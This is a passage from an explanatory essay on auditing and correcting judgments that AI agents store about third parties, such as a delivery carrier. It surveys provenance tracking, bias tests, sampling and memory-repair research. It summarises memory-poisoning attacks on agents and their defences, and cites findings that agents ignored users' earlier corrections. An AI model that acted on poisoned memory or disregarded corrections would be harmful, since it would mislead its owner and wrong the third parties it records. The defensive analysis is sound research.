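Some of the rules that developers publish for their models bear on people like Lind. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) commits to "safeguarding individuals’ privacy in their interactions with AI". That wording fits Lind, who exchanged emails with the agent, better than it fits a job applicant whom an agent only reads about. OpenAI also promised not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion". One workshop dropping one carrier hardly counts, but a blacklist shared by thousands of agents might.

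OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe other changes to the same rules. In September 2025, OpenAI added a principle that agents should "minimize and disclose irreversible actions". This favours asking the owner before sending an accusation, which is hard to take back once a stranger has read it. An update in August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which could include an owner's claim that Lind lied. An update on 29 October gave clearer guidance on memory and personalization, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

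Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave and why, distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude follows from third parties whose interests it should still weigh. It says Claude should not harm or deceive third parties on behalf of the people it works for, should consider privacy and fairness among other values, and should match its confidence to its evidence. It would be hard to reconcile those aims with an agent recording "Lind is dishonest" on its owner's word alone. But these principles are general, and none of these passages, from either company, says how much evidence an agent needs before it calls a named person dishonest, or gives that person a way to object.

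### Tracing a judgment to its sources

An auditor can start with one entry, such as "Corvane is unreliable", and list the entries it came from. The auditor then repeats this for each of those entries until only original documents remain, such as emails, order forms and tracking pages. The auditor checks that each document exists, concerns the right company and supports the entry. Documents about the same event, such as the tracking page and Lind's apology, count as one. Finally, the auditor lists what relied on the judgment, including the six bookings that went to other carriers.

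The audit depends on the agent having recorded the right links, which is difficult. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, explain why an obvious method fails. Suppose an agent calls a carrier unreliable if at least two of its last four deliveries were late, and three were late. To find the judgment's sources, the agent checks, for each delivery, whether the judgment would change if that delivery had been on time. It never would, because at least two late deliveries would remain, so the agent records no sources. If two of the three delays later turn out to be the workshop's fault, the agent has no record linking them to the judgment.

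Chae and colleagues suggest recording what they call a certificate, a set of sources that is enough by itself to establish the conclusion. Here, any two of the three late deliveries could serve as the certificate. The agent has to check the judgment again if a correction affects either of the two it recorded, but the judgment still stands if the correction affects only the third.

### Swapping the name

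Tracing can't show whether the agent would have judged a famous carrier with the same record more favorably. To test this, an auditor copies the agent's memory and removes the judgments from the copy but keeps the events. The auditor then replaces Corvane's name with the famous carrier's throughout, including in email addresses and signatures, and asks the agent to assess the carrier and decide whether to book it. The auditor runs each version several times because models don't always give the same answer. For a job applicant, the auditor could use names that suggest a different sex or ethnic group, as the hiring studies did.

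Suppose an auditor tests 40 delivery records, each under a famous name and an invented one. The agent reaches the same verdict on 30 of them. On the other ten, it is harsher on the invented carrier nine times and on the famous one once. If names made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be:

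2 × (10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.02

That is good evidence that the name matters. It doesn't prove that the agent is unreasonable, because the model may have accurate information about the famous carrier. Comparing two invented names, or two real small firms, avoids this problem but doesn't test whether the agent prefers famous firms.

Holding the evidence fixed also hides unfairness in how the agent collected it. Corvane has only one delivery on record because the agent stopped booking it, and the test gives the famous carrier the same one-delivery record. The auditor should also check whether the agent gives new carriers as many chances as established ones.

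### Checking a random sample

An owner with thousands of entries can't trace them all, but can number all the stored judgments about outsiders, have software pick some at random, and have a person compare each one picked with its original sources. The owner should decide in advance what counts as an error. A wrong date is easy to classify, but the owner needs a rule for judgments like calling a supplier "unreliable" after one late delivery. The rule could, for example, count any evaluation based on fewer than five orders as an error.

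Suppose the checker finds no errors in 60 entries. If the true error rate is p, the probability of that result is:

(1 − p)⁶⁰

With 95% confidence, the owner can rule out any error rate that would give this result less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%, so the owner can say only that the error rate is below about 5%. Garry Tan reports a collection with 24,585 pages on people. In a collection that large, a clean sample of 60 would still be compatible with nearly 1,200 pages containing errors.

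Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answer (3/60 = 5%). To get the limit down to 1%, the owner would need about 300 entries without an error. A single error among the 60 would raise the limit to about 7.7%. If a careless checker notices only four out of five errors and finds none among the 60, the limit is about 6.1%.

A sample of the whole memory may include few small firms, or few people from a particular group, so an owner who is worried about them should sample them separately. The sample also gives an entry the agent has never used the same weight as one it uses to decide every booking. It can't reveal what the agent failed to record, which might include Corvane's explanation, so the auditor should also sample emails and check whether the agent recorded them fairly.

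### Corvane disputes the entry

Suppose Corvane suspects that it lost the workshop's business because of the March delivery. It writes to dispute whatever the agent has stored and encloses the order form that shows the wrong address.

The workshop should first check that the message is from Corvane by contacting the company at an address or phone number it already has. Until then it shouldn't even confirm that an entry exists, because a rival could pose as Corvane to find out what Corvane's customers think. A person should handle the dispute, because an agent that changed its memory whenever someone emailed a request would be easy to manipulate.

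Next, the workshop suspends the entry and everything derived from it. The software keeps the text but stops retrieving it for bookings. Corvane could lose more orders if the entry stayed in use during the investigation. If an entry alleges fraud, the owner can approve each order by hand while the entry is suspended.

The entry traces back to the tracking page, Lind's apology and the owner's complaint. The owner compares Corvane's copy of the order form with the workshop's and finds the same wrong address on both. The delivery was late, but Corvane wasn't at fault, and nothing else supports calling it "unreliable". If the two copies had differed and the owner couldn't tell which was genuine, the fair outcome would have been to keep the record of the delay and add Corvane's account beside it.

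The workshop deletes "unreliable" and the sentence about Lind. It keeps the delivery record and adds a note that doesn't repeat the old accusation: "The delivery was late because the workshop supplied the wrong address. Do not count this against the carrier."

The agent then reviews the records that the judgment led to. It did make six bookings with other carriers, so it should keep those records but remove the phrase "a more dependable carrier". The entry "small carriers are risky" has lost some or all of its support, so the agent should rebuild it from any valid evidence that remains, or delete it if there is none.

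If the agent sent its opinion to another furniture maker, the workshop should send that firm a correction. The message should identify the original by its date, explain that the workshop has withdrawn it, and ask the firm to correct its own copies and tell anyone else it informed. The workshop can't force the firm to do so, which is why a record of recipients matters.

The old emails still exist, and the agent could draw the same conclusion from them again. The workshop therefore keeps a marker that stops the agent from citing the March delivery as evidence against Corvane. The marker should name the delivery without repeating the accusation. A reminder to the model may not be enough. Ding and colleagues cite a finding that agents mostly violated users' earlier corrections even when the agents recalled those corrections. It is safer for ordinary software to reject any new judgment that relies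 on the marked delivery.

Before telling Corvane the result, the workshop should ask the agent to plan several trial bookings and check that the old opinion doesn't reappear. Corvane will then have a fair record but still no on-time deliveries, so the owner might offer it a small order.

### Why deleting the visible entry fails

An owner who deletes "Corvane is unreliable" from an agent's memory may not have solved the problem, because summaries and saved procedures based on that judgment can remain. To measure how much survives, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, deleted or corrected items in records of agents using software tools and counted how many of the affected items the agents could still use.

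| Memory system | Still usable after a deletion | Still usable after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Zep | 69.8% | 76.5% |
| A-Mem | 72.1% | 79.4% |
| Mem0 | 74.6% | 80.2% |
| MemoRepair | 0% | 0% |

With the first three systems, more than 92% of the agent's later actions still used invalid information.

MemoRepair, the researchers' own system, first withdraws everything that depends on the changed item. It then rebuilds what it can from valid sources, and returns a rebuilt item to use only if it passes a check and the items it depends on have been repaired too. The 0% follows from this design, but it assumes a complete record of what influenced what, which few owners have. MemoRepair also restored only 22.4% of the items it could try to rebuild after a deletion, and 45.1% after a correction. Trying to repair every item would have restored just 24.6% and 48.8%, and taken much more work. A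 workshop that used such a system to remove a judgment about Corvane might lose some useful summaries of its other carriers.

Chae and colleagues ran a test closer to the workshop's situation. They gave an agent working for an invented supply chain 24 facts and later corrected the six that were false. The agent answered 90.7% of questions correctly when its old conclusions stayed in memory after the correction, and 99.6% when they were removed. Old conclusions could therefore mislead the agent even when the correct fact was in its memory.

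A partial record of sources can still work well. Chae and colleagues had a model note only the entries that materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains of reasoning, following these notes turned up only half of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact, but 95% to 100% of those that the correction made wrong. Following the same number of randomly chosen links turned up only about two-thirds of the wrong ones. However, every conclusion in the experiment followed from a fixed yes-or-no rule. A judgment such as "unreliable" has no such rule unless the owner supplies one, so it's less clear when a correction should overturn it.

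Existing systems do badly even at simpler versions of this task. Ding and colleagues cite a test on which systems scored 3% at carrying a change in one entry through to the entries that depend on it. They also cite evidence that supposedly forgotten information can return when a question uses another name for the same thing. So an owner who searches for "Corvane Freight" might miss entries that say "Mara's company". Wang and colleagues point out that deleting a conclusion doesn't revise the records of what the agent did because of it.

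### Tracking where an entry came from

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes one of the more complete systems for recording provenance. Each entry carries a digital signature that identifies its writer, a list of the entries it came from, and a weight for each that estimates its influence. A tamper-evident log records new entries and deletions. An entry counts as untrusted if it descends from an untrusted source, such as a web page, through a chain of sufficiently strong links. The agent can read an untrusted entry but can't use it to justify a sensitive action such as a payment.

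In a controlled test with three kinds of planted entry, all three attacks succeeded against an unprotected memory. Signatures alone stopped only one. They couldn't stop an attack in which the agent summarised planted text and signed the summary itself, because the signature was genuine. MemLineage stopped all three. In another test, Ouyang and Hou used a deliberately vulnerable agent, and attacks succeeded on all six banking tasks without MemLineage and on none with it.

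The system can lose track of a source when a claim passes through many summaries. Suppose the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link is 0.7 times as strong as the one before it. The fifth link has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. A system that ignores links below 0.30 would miss it, and Ouyang and Hou put the safe threshold for such a chain at 0.10 or lower. A lower threshold keeps more links but also restricts more harmless entries.

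MemLineage's design handles attacks better than disputes. It gives the owner's messages the highest level of trust and outside content the lowest. The owner's claim that "Mara Lind lied" would count as trusted, while Lind's explanation would probably count as untrusted. This ranking is sensible for deciding whose instructions to follow, but it is a poor guide to who is telling the truth. A memory that stores judgments about outsiders needs to record which side of a dispute each source is on, separately from the source's trust level.

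### Revising beliefs and checking new entries

Logicians have studied how to remove a belief without leaving behind others that imply it. If an agent's memory contains "Corvane was late" and "Any carrier that is late is unreliable," deleting "Corvane is unreliable" achieves little, because the agent can infer it again. The best-known rules for such cases are called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Under these rules, the agent must also give up at least one of the two remaining beliefs, while keeping as many of its other beliefs as it can.

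Ding and colleagues cite a memory system whose developer proved that its updates and removals follow the AGM rules. The system keeps old versions, so an owner could see what the agent believed in March and how that changed. But the rules don't determine which belief to give up. In their standard form, they also require new information to be treated as true, so the system would accept a false complaint as easily as the news about the wrong address. A language model also has to turn "let us down" into a precise statement before any logic can apply to it, and it may do that badly.

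An owner can use old versions to restore a memory, but this doesn't recover the business that the subject lost. Only 27 of the 435 works in Ding and colleagues' survey offer any way to reverse a change. Restoring an earlier version can also cause new damage. If that version predates a payment to a carrier, the agent might pay the carrier again.

Keeping a bad judgment out of memory would be better than correcting it later. Ding and colleagues describe a design in which new entries wait in quarantine until the system has checked where they came from and who authorised them. Kwon tested a narrower check, in which software tries to recompute a conclusion from the note meant to support it. After a correction, models recovered the right answer from 93% of the notes that passed and from none of those that failed. The check works for sums, and it could work for "unreliable" if the owner defined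 the word, for example as more than 20% of orders late over at least ten orders. Under that definition, the judgment about Corvane would have failed the check immediately.

Not every check improves a memory. Chen and colleagues tested a filter that accepted only entries agreeing with the majority. It might reject the news about the wrong address because six earlier notes called other carriers more dependable.

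### When the judgment is in the model weights

Model weights, unlike persistent memory, have no line of text that a developer can edit to correct a false association. The developer can hide the association with a filter or try to remove it through unlearning, which adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data.

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its replies when it was about to write certain names. One was that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor it had falsely said went to prison for bribery. Another was "David Mayer", which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake. A filter like this affects everyone with the same name. It is even less suitable for an agent, because a filter on "Mara Lind" could stop the agent from writing to her, but the agent could still read its judgment of her and book another carrier.

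Unlearning aims to remove the association itself, but it is hard to do and to verify. Ding and colleagues cite work in which rephrased questions recovered a concept that a model had supposedly unlearned. The result can also depend on the order of the model's training stages, and few developers of agent memory record that order. A dishonest provider could also keep the data and still pass an outside verification test.

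Some memory systems also use an agent's experience to train small sets of additional weights. If a developer trained such a set on the six bookings, the agent might avoid Corvane even with an empty memory. The safest remedy would be to discard the set and train a new one on corrected records, which is practical only because the set is small.

Persistent memory can also compensate for an error in the model's weights. If the model confuses Lind with someone else with the same name, the owner can store a verified note about who she is. The model may then answer correctly, though the confusion could return whenever the agent fails to retrieve the note.

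### The case against letting subjects contest entries

A timber dealer who sends false invoices has at least as much reason to dispute an entry as Corvane does. If every complaint suspended a warning, dishonest firms would complain constantly. Large firms could also pay staff to challenge every criticism, while a man with one lorry might never find the time. Allowing firms to contest entries could then bias agents' memories toward those that already have the advantage.

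These are good reasons not to let subjects delete entries, but a right to contest an entry only requires the owner to look at the evidence. If the workshop has the dealer's invoice and proof that no timber arrived, the warning should stay, and the dealer shouldn't get another review without new evidence. The owner can also limit what a suspension does. For example, an agent might stop rejecting the dealer automatically but still need a person's approval before it pays. To help smaller firms, an owner could review serious judgments without waiting for a complaint.

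Access creates a different problem, because an agent's notes may contain more than the disputed judgment. The page on Corvane might include the highest price the workshop is willing to pay, or a private remark by its warehouse manager. Corvane doesn't need those details, so the workshop could show it only the alleged event, the date and the evidence count. This works less well when the evidence comes from a person. If only one employee met the driver, "a member of staff reported rudeness" would identify that employee. In a serious case, an outside reviewer could read the full record and tell Corvane only the outcome. A small workshop won't pay for that over a late delivery, so some subjects will have to accept an incomplete explanation.

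The privacy objection is harder to answer. To show where a judgment came from, the agent has to keep emails, names, dates and perhaps the reasons for each decision. Lind might prefer that the workshop forget her rather than keep a perfectly documented file on her. Ding and colleagues describe a direct conflict between permanent logs, which make a memory easy to audit, and the right to have data deleted. The marker that prevents relearning is also a record, so it has the same problem on a smaller scale.

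The workshop can store less data by linking to an email it already keeps instead of copying it into memory, deleting the link when the judgment expires, and attaching the marker to an order number instead of Lind's name. The results from Chae and colleagues suggest that it may not need every link either. But their method still uses all the relevant facts when it rebuilds a conclusion, so it reduces the number of links more than the amount of personal data. For a trivial opinion, the best choice may be to store no judgment, because then there is nothing to document or dispute.

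### Can a non-user contest an entry today?

Ding and colleagues compared the public documentation for memory in several products, including ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Claude Code. Users can generally inspect, change or delete some of what the system remembers, and administrators can restrict it. The comparison lists no controls for people who are mentioned in another user's stored memory. The controls that Meta advertises for Muse and OpenAI advertises for ChatGPT are also for the user.

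The closest thing to an exception is a form that lets anyone, even without an account, ask OpenAI to remove their personal data from ChatGPT's answers. The form covers ChatGPT's answers in general, not a note in one workshop's memory. Lind would have to write to the workshop and hope someone there knew how to find the entry. Developers could make this easier by having agents include a contact address for disputes in every message they send to outsiders, though a carrier that the agent had stopped writing to would never receive the address.
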